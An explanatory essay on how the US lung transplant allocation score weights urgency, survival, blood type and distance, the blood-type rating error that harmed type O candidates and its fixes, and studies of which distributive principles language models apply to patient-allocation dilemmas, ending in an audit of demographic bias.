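score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

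Each *r* is a rating from 0 to 1 on one criterion, and each *w* is that criterion's weight, the most points it can contribute. The weights add up to 100. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) lists the weights at the launch.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
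| Biology: blood type | 5 |
| Biology: antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 |
| Biology: height | 5 |
| Access: under 18 | 20 |
| Access: has previously donated an organ | 5 |
| Placement efficiency: cost and difficulty of moving the lung | 10 |

Two common methods derive such weights from people's judgments. One is to ask people directly, as in the analytic hierarchy process, which OPTN used to consult the public. Participants compare two aims at a time and say how much more one matters than the other. If someone says urgency matters twice as much as biology and five times as much as distance, the implied weights are in the ratio 10 : 5 : 2, or 59, 29 and 12 per cent. The other method, revealed preference analysis, infers the weights from people's choices. Valapour and colleagues, in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation* (2022), report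 that several rounds of this analysis gave 15 per cent to biology and 20 per cent to patient access, which has 25 per cent in the adopted score.

Before setting the remaining weights, OPTN's lung committee looked at simulations that gave placement efficiency 10, 15 or 20 points and weighted urgency either the same as survival after transplant or twice as much. It chose 10 points for placement efficiency and equal weights for urgency and survival.

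Two hypothetical adults, H and J, illustrate how the weights work. H has type O blood, is sicker than J, and is far from the donor hospital. J has type A blood and is close to the hospital. Neither gets points for height, antibodies or access. The donor lungs are type O, so both can accept them.

| | Weight | H's rating | H's points | J's rating | J's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 0.32 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
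| Survival after transplant | 25 | 0.72 | 18.0 | 0.76 | 19.0 |
| Blood type | 5 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.0 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| **Total** | | | **30.5** | | **33.0** |

J gets the first offer because of distance. If placement efficiency had no weight and the other weights rose in proportion, H would lead by 29.4 to 26.7. The order changes when the weight on efficiency is about 5 points. A committee could defend 4 points as easily as 10, and at 4 H would get the first offer.

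The ratings matter as much as the weights, although a survey about weights doesn't cover them. Blood type has a weight of 5 in the table, but H, whose blood type is the hardest to match, gets less than half a point for it.

### Fewer lungs for type O candidates

People's blood contains antibodies against whichever of the A and B markers their cells lack. Type O cells have neither marker, so type O patients can normally accept only type O organs, while patients of any blood type can normally accept a type O organ. Type O candidates could have accepted lungs from 50 per cent of 2,751 American lung donors in 2019, type B candidates from 62 per cent, type A candidates from 86 per cent, and type AB candidates from all of them.

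Type O candidates can receive only type O lungs. They make up about half of the waiting list, so supply and demand roughly balance as long as nearly all type O lungs go to them. The old system protected this balance by generally offering lungs to candidates with the donor's blood type before those with a different but compatible type. The composite score replaced that priority with blood type points, partly so that a very urgent type A patient could come ahead of a more stable type O patient.

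OPTN calculated those points from *x*, the share of donors a candidate cannot accept, using a steep curve:

*r* = (100^*x* − 1) / 99

The same curve applied to height and antibodies, and it reserved most of the points for people who can accept almost no donors. For type O, *x* is 0.50 and *r* is only 0.091, which multiplied by 5 gives 0.455 points. Type A candidates got 0.0455. A type O candidate who used to come first for most type O lungs now led a type A candidate by only 0.41 points out of 100, and J gains many times that by being closer.

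The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because 2021 simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, predicted that type O candidates would get transplants faster under every version of the score. More weight seemed likely to give them too much priority. But the simulations allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the extra type O transplants were operations that no surgeon would perform.

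OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating* explains that the live system screened out incompatible donors correctly from the start. It also ranked patients as the published formula required, so checking the software against the policy would have found nothing wrong. OPTN had said that one goal of the new score was to increase opportunities for patients who are hard to match. The formula reduced those opportunities for type O candidates, so the value drift was present from the start.

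| | Three months before launch | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O candidates | 308 | 276 |
| Their share of all lung transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O candidates | 86.3% | 67.5% |

Transplants rose and waiting times fell for every blood type except O, for which waiting times rose. Urgency did not differ significantly between blood types when candidates joined the list. By the time of transplant, type O recipients had significantly more urgency points than other recipients, which suggests they got sicker while waiting.

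Estimates of how many transplants type O candidates lost are disputed. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024), OPTN put the shortfall at roughly 35 in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated that type O patients had probably lost 138 transplants because of the error. The lower figure is close to the fall in the number of type O transplants, from 308 to 276. But the total number of lung transplants was growing. If type O candidates had kept their old share, they would have received about 80 more transplants than they did in those three months alone, so a figure well above 35 is plausible for the six months the first scale was in use.

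### How OPTN found the problem

The committee had already argued about how much weight blood type should get, and had included transplants by blood type in its monitoring plan. The first report, in July 2023, four months after launch, showed the fall. SRTR staff then investigated why real transplants differed from the forecast and found the error in the simulation.

This depended on OPTN having said what the score was for. If nobody had promised to help people who are hard to match, a rise in transplants for type A patients and a fall for type O would not have counted as a problem. The formula was also public, so the committee could trace the fall in type O transplants to a few tenths of a point and work out what a different curve would do. OPTN could also change the policy quickly. It shortened the public comment period to two weeks from the usual minimum of 45 days, its board approved a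 new scale on 22 September, and the scale took effect on 27 September.

Monitoring by blood type works only for groups someone has thought to list, so finding the problem involved luck. It also finds harm only after patients have suffered it. A simple table of donor blood type against recipient blood type would have exposed the impossible transplants in 2021, and OPTN later added that table to its monitoring plan.

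The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained in a letter, quoted by the Tribune, that OPTN's six-month report had buried the error in the middle, "hidden in plain sight". OPTN replied that its monitoring had worked as intended and that it had told the right people. It refused to release its analysis of how the mistake happened, arguing that confidentiality makes people candid. That may well be true, but without the analysis, other organisations that build such simulations have little to learn from.

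### The revised scale

The committee's leaders compared 11 new rating scales. Some gave extra points only when donor and candidate had identical blood types. Others set the points by how many candidates were waiting for each compatible donor, or by the current medical urgency of type O patients at transplant. The committee worried that scales of this last kind would need frequent updating and preferred to keep using the share of incompatible donors, which changes slowly.

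The committee had to choose a scale without a proper new simulator. A team associated with MIT corrected an older version of the simulation, and SRTR re-sorted real match lists from the previous four months under each scale. The older simulation relied on outdated records of which offers hospitals accept. The re-sorted lists reflected current behaviour but assumed that whoever now held the accepting patient's place in the queue would also accept the lung. Both methods gave results in the same direction for the scale the committee chose, which was some reassurance after the first failure.

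That scale first divides *x* by 0.50, so that type O reaches the top, and then uses a gentler curve:

*r* = (25^(*x*/0.50) − 1) / 24

| Blood type | Points from March 2023 | Points from 27 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

The weight on blood type stayed at 5. In the modelling, changing the curve had generally worked better than raising the weight, because it helped type O candidates without adding to deaths on the list. In the invented case, H now scores 35.0 and leads J, who scores 33.3.

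Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared about 2,800 adult candidates from the 201 days before the revision with a similar number from the 201 days after it. They adjusted for urgency, expected survival after transplant, height, antibodies and transplant centre. Before the revision, type O candidates received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of type A candidates. Afterwards, they received them at 0.52 times the earlier type A rate, an increase of 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47). Type O candidates still had the lowest rate of any blood type, and the rates for the other types did not change significantly.

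When the supply of lungs is fixed, giving more to one group should leave fewer for the rest. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened if the revised scale had applied from the launch and the total number of transplants had stayed the same.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths and removals as too ill |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
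| AB | about 0 | about 0 |

The total comes to about 105 deaths and removals under either scale. The revision was a correction in favour of fair access, and a hospital system that cared only about saving the most lives would have had no reason to make it. (The researchers call this part exploratory, and several of them work for SRTR, whose simulation contained the original error.)

The revision also unintentionally narrowed the gap between tall and short candidates. Short candidates wait longer because they need small lungs. A candidate 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 1.65 times that of a candidate 160 cm tall before the revision and 1.42 times after it, although the points for height did not change. In a weighted sum, changing the points for one criterion alters how often each of the others decides the order. Lyden and colleagues warn that the size and direction of these side effects can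 be counterintuitive.

The lung committee reviewed two years of data in October 2025. OPTN (2025) reports that candidates of every blood type were getting transplants faster than before March 2023, and that deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly for types O and B. But the other blood types had gained more, so type O candidates were further behind them than under the old system. Someone who cares how badly off people are in absolute terms, as Parfit did, can call this progress. But OPTN had promised "more proportional access", which compares groups, and by that standard the disparity remained.

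New simulations suggested that giving blood type more weight would narrow the gap without more deaths or longer journeys, although some of the gap remained even when blood type counted for half of the score. Keeping the weight at 5 left little room for improvement because type O candidates already had the maximum. The committee planned to propose another change to the blood type points, but the board's next change to the score was about distance.

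### The dispute over distance

When a lung becomes available, the organisation that recovered it is supposed to work down the ranked list. Sometimes it skips ahead, often because time is running out, which is called allocation out of sequence. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that the practice had increased since the composite score was introduced. The median distance lungs travelled rose from 193 nautical miles in the three months before the score to 417 in the three months after the blood type revision.

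HRSA linked the increase in skipping to the new score, because skipping had increased most where the score had made logistics harder. When coordinators ignore the ranking, the weights the committee chose don't determine who receives an organ. In 2024, coordinators placed about 15 per cent of lungs out of sequence. Type O candidates received 87 per cent of the type O lungs placed in sequence, but only 78 per cent of those placed out of sequence.

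The lung committee doubted that distance was the main cause. According to OPTN (2025), one member pointed out that each centre has an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient, so going through the first 20 patients could take 11 hours however close the centres were. Skipping was also already falling without any change to the score. On 17 November 2025, all 12 members who voted chose to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring. When asked for a fallback, nine chose to raise placement efficiency from 10 points to 15, with fewer points for journeys over 400 nautical miles, and three abstained.

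In simulations, this option shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and cut the number of centres in the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. SRTR's representative warned that counting deaths could miss patients who survive the wait but reach surgery in much worse condition.

Three days later the board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN's record of the meeting. The change took effect on 7 May 2026. Every other weight fell by the same proportion, so urgency and survival after transplant are now worth 23.6 points each, and a type O candidate gets 4.72 points for blood type. If the distance ratings in the invented case stay the same, J again scores higher, by 36.5 to 35.3, though neither patient's health or location has changed since the first calculation.

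Public comment, which usually comes before such a change, opened on 20 May and closed on 3 July. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient charity, campaigned against the measure with the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation and other patient groups. They objected to the use of emergency powers and to the likely effect on type O candidates and patients with many antibodies. Lung programme directors in California and Washington wrote that the change works against a main purpose of the 2023 score, to make location matter less.

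Some doctors also expressed support in comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Thomas Kaleekal, listed in the November minutes as a member of the lung committee, argued that any allocation out of sequence is unfair to the people on the list. Neeraj Sinha at first opposed the change but then partly reversed that view, reasoning that giving distance more weight might reduce the incentive to keep patients waiting until they are extremely ill. Sinha accepted that deaths on the list might rise temporarily.

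Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University have since modelled the new weights with data on 3,917 candidates at 61 centres. RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, reports that 23.9 per cent of the candidates ranked in the top ten under the old weights dropped out of it under the new ones. Type O candidates were among those who lost the most priority. The study confirms that 5 points are enough to reorder the front of the queue, but it doesn't show how many people will die as a result or whether coordinators will follow the new list more closely than the old one.

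Much of the argument depends on whether the heavier weight on distance stops coordinators from skipping down the list. If it does, type O candidates could get back some of the lungs they now lose that way, which would offset part of their lower priority. If it doesn't, they have lost priority in exchange for shorter flights. In June 2026 a board member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation by organ so that people could judge the change, and HRSA replied that it was still building them (OPTN, 2026). The emergency measure expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

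## Which distributive principles language models apply by default

Researchers infer a language model's default distributive principles from the patients it picks, because it has no published weights for each criterion like those of the American lung score. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results at first seem to conflict. In one study, models almost never tossed a coin between two kidney patients, while in another they nearly always left the choice to chance.

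### Inferring a rule from choices

Three of the ventilator patients from the invented case show how the inference works. Patient A has a 0.50 chance of surviving with a ventilator, a 0.10 chance without one, and 50 years left to live if they survive. For B the figures are 0.90, 0.30 and 12 years, and for C they are 0.80, 0.50 and 25 years. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and asks a model to choose between these patients two at a time.

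| Rule | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest survival on the ventilator | B | C | B |
| Largest gain in survival | B | A | B |
| Most life-years gained | A | A | C |
| Lowest survival without the ventilator | A | A | B |

No two rows are the same, so three questions are enough to tell these four rules apart, but other rules could produce the same answers. A model that ignored survival chances and picked whoever had more years left would choose A, A and C, as would a model that maximized life-years. To separate those two rules, the hospital would need another pair, in which the patient with more years left gains almost nothing from the ventilator.

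Language models usually generate their answers partly at random, so researchers ask each question many times. A model that picked between two options with equal probability would give ten identical answers in only about one of every 500 sets of ten. Such a result is therefore good evidence of a settled preference, while a six-to-four split could easily be chance.

None of the studies below tests these four rules directly. Most describe patients by age, habits or diagnosis, and several rules can explain the same choice.

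### Age, drinking and dependents

Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. They began with 14 pairs from an earlier study of human choices. Each patient was described by age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependents. Each model judged each pair 60 times. When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with the human majority in choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The models disagreed about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer.

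The next experiment tested which attribute matters more. It used eight invented patients, covering every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day), and health status (healthy or in remission from skin cancer). In 19 of the 28 possible pairs, one patient is at least as well placed on all three attributes, so almost any rule gives the same answer. Only the other nine pairs, such as a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker, show which attribute takes priority.

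When one patient was younger and the other drank less, the 289 human participants tended to choose the younger patient, while many models chose the lighter drinker. Some models based every choice on a single attribute. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or illness, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and might pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had also had cancer.

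A rule like this orders patients the way a dictionary orders words, using the second criterion only to break ties on the first. In the lung score, by contrast, enough urgency can make up for distance. A hospital that adopted a rule balancing several criteria could therefore end up with a tool that applied just one. Testing one attribute at a time would not reveal this, because a model that ranks by age first and a model that ranks by drinking first both choose the younger patient when only age differs.

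Dickerson and colleagues also tested the models on harder cases that had divided people in earlier research, and the models often chose the option that only a minority of people had chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. Favoring patients who would gain more years is close to maximizing life-years, but favoring those who would work more hours looks more like rewarding social usefulness, which a transplant service might well not want in its rule.

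### When models leave the choice to chance

In the same study, models rarely chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers reworded that option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "both patients are too similar".

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found nearly the opposite. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026. Seven of the models can answer either directly or after written reasoning, and the researchers tested these both ways, for a total of 19 configurations.

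In one test, language models choose which of two patients should get a kidney, or decide randomly. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour. Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs but has stopped, and B's doctor expects no relapse and the same recovery and life expectancy as A's. The models decided randomly in 82.6 per cent of their answers. Configurations with reasoning chose A 9.4 per cent of the time, and those without it 24.7 per cent. In an earlier survey that put this question to people, 67.6 per cent chose A and 3.2 per cent chose B.

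The models did this even though they held B about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But the models agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour, averaging 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people.

The researchers also collected written reasoning from five configurations. Of the answers that rated B highly responsible but still chose randomly, 97 per cent acknowledged the responsibility and gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. The researchers classified the answers with a simple keyword search, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

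Whether B could have known the risk affected models' choices more than people's. Models chose A in 24.2 per cent of trials when both patients had known the risk, and in 7.5 per cent when neither had known it or had easy access to the information, while human answers hardly changed. The paper gives two sets of figures for configurations without reasoning, a fall from 37.4 to 12.6 per cent and a fall from 30.6 to 10.3 per cent, but both are drops of about two-thirds. A model that holds patients less responsible for risks they could not have known about will tend to be more lenient towards patients from places with poor health information, which some hospitals would welcome and others would not have expected.

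One exception was Llama 4 Scout, which chose A almost every time and never randomized. The format also affected the results. Each model answered many versions of the case in one conversation, and random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent when every question had its own conversation. A lottery was still the most common answer, but the higher figure partly reflects the influence of earlier exchanges in the same conversation.

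### Why the two results differ

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences between the test cases. Dickerson and colleagues' patients differed in age, health or dependents, which gave a model a basis for choosing between them. In the newer study, patients A and B have the same prospects as each other, with or without the kidney, so saving the most lives, maximizing life-years and putting the sickest first give no reason to choose one over the other. Most of the newer models therefore leave the choice between equal candidates to chance, as Persad and colleagues would.

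This doesn't account for all the cases, because the patients in some of the older pairs differed only in drinking, and the models still mostly chose the lighter drinker. They may have treated heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would go worse. The newer cases rule out that inference by stating that the patients' prospects are equal.

A variant about hip replacements, where smoking raises the risk of infection after surgery, gives this idea some support. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85 per cent of the hip trials, whereas it randomized in every kidney and lung cancer trial. Across all the models, however, the difference between hips and the other conditions was not statistically significant. Only one model, Llama 3.3, appears in both studies, so newer training could also be part of the explanation. Running the same models on both sets of cases would help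 settle the question.

Whether the newer default counts as value drift depends on the rule the hospital has adopted. Most of these models follow a rule that ignores past behaviour more closely than the public would, but they depart in most cases from a rule that counts behaviour against a patient. A hospital that takes a model's advice to decide randomly should use a proper random number generator, because Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models randomized badly even at rock-paper-scissors.

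### Justice and the price of treatment

Medical ethics often works with four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (helping the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (using resources fairly). Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, wrote 208 short cases about rare diseases, each with two defensible options that served different principles. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases, and six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them. Eleven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, then answered with a single letter. For each principle the researchers calculated a win rate:

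win rate = cases where the model chose that principle's option ÷ cases where the principle was at stake

Justice had the highest win rate in every model, from 57 to 70 per cent. The paper divides justice into four kinds: meeting the greatest need, correcting disadvantage, equal distribution, and the greatest overall benefit. Most of the justice choices fell under equal distribution, and the paper concludes that models favour equal shares over need.

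The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, mainly because of how the researchers defined equality. They based it on whether a therapy that costs around $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model can therefore score for equality by declining to fund the therapy, which is not the same as giving patients equal shares or equal chances. A hospital trying to save the most lives would also decline it if the money could save more people elsewhere, and so would an insurer that only wanted to cut costs.

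The published head-to-head comparisons also test justice only against autonomy and beneficence. When a model rejects a costly drug despite the patient's wishes, that choice does not show what the model would do if the money could go to a sicker patient. Comparing equality with need would require cases in which the model has to choose between them.

Zhao and colleagues report a second pattern, which they call authority bias. The three GPT models from OpenAI's paid service were more likely to choose the autonomy option when the case named an individual or a medical team as the decision-maker than when it named a committee. The odds were 5.7 times as high for an individual and 3.7 times as high for a medical team. The odds of choosing the beneficence option also rose.

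If this is a real effect, a hospital could change its tool's priorities just by writing "the committee must decide" in the prompt. But the researchers identified the decision-maker after the cases were written and did not vary it within a case. About 90% of the three models' answers to justice cases concerned committees (324, compared with 27 for medical teams and 6 for individuals).

That imbalance could produce much of the pattern by itself. Suppose a model's choices don't depend on who decides, and it picks autonomy in 30 per cent of cases that set it against justice and 65 per cent of cases that set it against beneficence. If all the committee cases set autonomy against justice and all the individual cases set it against beneficence, the odds of the model choosing autonomy would be 4.3 times as high when an individual decides as when a committee does. A counterfactual audit, which changes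 one detail of a case and checks whether the decision changes, would show how much of the effect is real.

### Weights inferred from fifty dilemmas

Chandak and colleagues used the same four principles but estimated how much weight each one carries. Their 50 cases each offer two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. A language model drafted the cases and tagged each option as promoting a principle (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0). Doctors then reviewed the drafts and revised the tags in 18 of the 50 cases. Subtracting the second option's tag from the first gives a difference Δ for each principle. If *P* is the chance that a model picks the first option, the formula is

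ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + *w*₃Δ₃ + *w*₄Δ₄

where the numbers stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The left side is the logit, or log-odds, of *P*. The researchers know the Δs and the choices, and find the weights *w* that fit best. They then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent, by dividing each e^(*w*/0.262) by the sum of all four. The constant 0.262 came from simulations with invented decision-makers whose true priorities they knew.

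The team asked 12 models in January 2026 and 25 American physicians over the following months. It added GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The table shows pooled results for the physicians and individual results for five of the models.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
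| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

Every model gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group. But individual physicians varied widely, and eight of the original 12 models were no further from the group than most single physicians. The four outliers were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro.

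The shares make the differences look bigger than they are in practice. If one option is better for the patient's health by one step, the other respects the patient's wishes more by one step, and nothing else differs, the formula implies that GPT-5.2 would choose the healthier option 65 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent. That gap is real, but much smaller than the one between 67.6 and 6.1. Models also tend to give the same answer every time they see a case, so a prediction of 65 per cent describes their average over many cases and does not explain the choice in each one.

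The tags are another weakness. When eight physicians retagged the options without seeing the original tags, they agreed with each other only 59 per cent of the time. With the new tags, just six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed much less. The evidence that GPT-5.2 was further from these physicians than Gemini 3 Pro was is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for either model's top principle is much weaker.

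On the original tags, beneficence came first in eight of the 12 models and justice in only three, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that justice came first in all 11 of their models. The two teams share several members and use similar tagging methods, so the difference probably comes from the models and especially the cases. Rare-disease cases about $2 million drugs are likely to prompt answers about budgets. DeepSeek's models leaned strongly towards justice in both studies.

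### Steady models and divided doctors

Chandak and colleagues put each case to each model ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82 per cent of cases. The physicians were far more divided, splitting about 18 to 7 in the typical case. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. The models' consistency on a case was almost uncorrelated with the physicians' agreement on it. Dickerson and colleagues found the same contrast in their 14 kidney cases, where 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of each model's answers.

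Each physician answered each case once, so these figures compare one model's consistency with disagreement among many people. They don't show that any single physician would change their mind more often than a model. But a patient in a hospital with 25 doctors can ask for a second opinion, which may well differ from the first. If the hospital relies on one model, every patient with the same problem gets the same answer to a question on which doctors disagree.

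A hospital that has adopted a rule wants a model to apply it consistently, but consistency is a problem when the rule came with the software and the hospital didn't choose it. The model's explanations can hide this consistency, because they usually mention considerations on both sides before recommending one. A doctor who reads a single answer could think the decision was close, even though the model would make the same recommendation every time.

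Using several models would bring back some variety, since the 12 models differed from each other about as much as the physicians did. But someone would have to decide which models to include and how to combine their answers, and that choice would be an allocation rule too.

### Triage questions with set answers

Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, tested models against a rule that emergency services use. Their TRIAGE benchmark consists of 87 patient descriptions, each with a set answer, from training material for START, an American system for disasters, and its children's version. To save as many lives as possible, staff sort casualties into those with minor injuries, those who can wait, those who need treatment at once, and those unlikely to survive.

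The six models were already old when the paper appeared, and the most capable were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. All except a small Mistral model consistently scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The GPT and Claude models erred more often by putting patients in a category that uses too many resources, and the two open models by putting them in one that uses too few.

The researchers consider giving too little care a worse mistake than giving too much. In a disaster, though, giving one patient too much care can lead to another's death. The researchers' ranking of the categories also treats patients unlikely to survive as the second most resource-intensive group, because they still get comfort care. Wrongly giving up on a patient who could have waited for treatment would therefore count, oddly, as too much care.

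Telling GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mixtral to follow utilitarian principles, which come close to the purpose of triage, significantly lowered their accuracy. A plain description of the four triage categories worked best. The scores are of little use for judging current models, but a hospital with a written rule could use the same method to test a tool on the hospital's own worked examples.

### Choosing a fair division and producing one

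A model can also follow one rule when it picks from a list of allocations and another when it draws up the allocation itself. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) studied this with ordinary goods. In one example, the first person values items A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving C to the first person and A to the second leaves each with 35, which is equal but leaves B unused. Giving A to the first person and B and C to the second yields 45 and 65, the best possible result for whoever ends up worse off. Giving A and C to the first person and B to the second yields 80 and 40, the highest possible total.

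Researchers asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest division of goods in ten problems. In one problem, 32.6 per cent of human answers were perfectly equal. GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. But when the researchers listed several divisions of the same goods and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the equal one more than 80 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 hardly ever picked equal divisions, even from a list.

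The models' explanations suggest a possible reason, which is that they gave out items one at a time, each to whoever valued it most, and so may never have reached the equal division. Under the first section's test of perfect predictions, this would count as an error for GPT-4o and Claude but as a different rule for the other two models. Recipients would get an unequal division either way. A hospital that asks a model to draft an allocation plan may therefore get a plan based on a different rule than a hospital that asks it to choose between finished plans.

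### Lives, need, equality and lotteries

These studies leave large gaps in the evidence on saving the most lives, the principle that matters most in a crisis. The older models' preference for younger patients is consistent with maximizing life-years, but also with giving priority to people who have lived the fewest years, or with a guess that young people recover better from surgery. None of the experiments varies only how much a treatment raises the chance of survival. A simple first test would be to ask about patients A, B and C, who differ only in that respect.

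The evidence on need is even weaker because most of it comes from a comparison that did not test need against equality. Equality also means something different in each study. It means the same outcome for everyone in Hosseini and Khanna's problems and restraint on costly drugs in the rare-disease cases, so the results together do not support a general finding that language models are egalitarian.

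The firmest finding is that most of the 2026 models leave the choice to a lottery when two patients have equal prospects and differ only in past behaviour. This result held under several wordings and for three medical conditions.

| Study | Models | Newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues | 6 | Mixtral 8x22B (2024) |
| Hosseini and Khanna | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) |
| Dickerson and colleagues | 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
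| Zhao and colleagues | 11 | GPT-5 (2025) |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 12 | GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) |
| Chandak and colleagues | 13 | GPT-5.6 Sol (tested July 2026) |

Only the last two include models from 2026, and companies have released newer ones since. The findings about dominant attributes and unequal divisions may no longer hold. But hospitals can keep using a model long after its successor appears, so results on older models still matter to anyone running one.

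### From tidy cases to working tools

The experiments use exact ties, in which patients are identical except for one old habit, but real patients always differ in other ways too. If one patient has a 71 per cent chance of survival and another has 70, a model might treat them as tied and recommend a lottery, or it might give the bed to the first. The experiments don't show which of these defaults a model applies, though the difference would affect thousands of patients.

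A working tool is also more likely to read one record at a time and assign an urgency level than to compare two patients directly. The levels then determine the ranking. A model that would toss a coin between a former smoker and another patient when it sees them together could still rate the former smoker slightly less urgent when it sees each alone. The TRIAGE questions come closest to this format, but they describe a fixed moment, while in practice casualties get better or worse and new ones keep arriving. Kirch and colleagues state that their work does not suggest using these models for real triage.

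The answer also depends on context. Starting a fresh conversation reduced how often a lottery was chosen by 19 percentage points, and details such as a patient's race or the order of the options can 

alter a choice. A hospital's instructions would probably change the answer further, and the default would matter most in cases those instructions don't cover.

These experiments are better for identifying preferences that a hospital's tool might have than for predicting how often they will appear. If a model always prefers the lighter drinker in a simple test, the hospital has good reason to check its own tool for the same preference. Even if the model passes, the hospital still needs to run its own past cases through the tool, in the format staff will use.

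## How patient descriptions and wording change a language model's choice

Adopted rules for allocating medical resources usually forbid some considerations as well as requiring others. American rules, for example, ban disability bias in hospital care and the use of race in kidney-function estimates for transplant candidates. A language model processes the whole description of a patient, including job, race and choice of words, so a forbidden detail can affect its answer even if it isn't on any list of criteria.

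Researchers look for such effects with counterfactual audits. Suppose a hospital's rule excludes occupation. The hospital gives a model two matching patient records, one for a cleaner and one for a banker, then swaps the jobs and runs the model again. If the model chooses the patient listed as the cleaner both times, it is using occupation, which the rule excludes.

### Thirty thousand forced choices

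In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) audited OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest on 8 October 2025. They invented 8,748 patients, one for each combination of age, gender, race, grooming, occupation, connections at the hospital, public profile and donations. They then paired off the patients in each of seven scenarios about allocating a resource, such as a place with a complex-care team, a fast specialist appointment or a financial support package. They told the model that both patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. For each of the 30,618 pairs, the model had to choose Patient A or Patient B and give each patient a priority score from 0 to 100.

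The patients in each pair differed in at least two details, so no single comparison isolates one of them. The researchers separated the effects with a formula:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = effect of being listed first + effects of A's details + effects of B's details

Here *P* is the chance that the model picks Patient A, who always came first in the prompt. The fitted formula shows how often the model would choose one patient over another who differs in only one detail, if each came first half the time. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent in every row of this table.

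| Patient | Compared with | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Non-binary | Man | 60.0% |
| Woman | Man | 56.8% |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 47.4% |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 41.1% |
| Large public following | Not publicly known | 33.9% |
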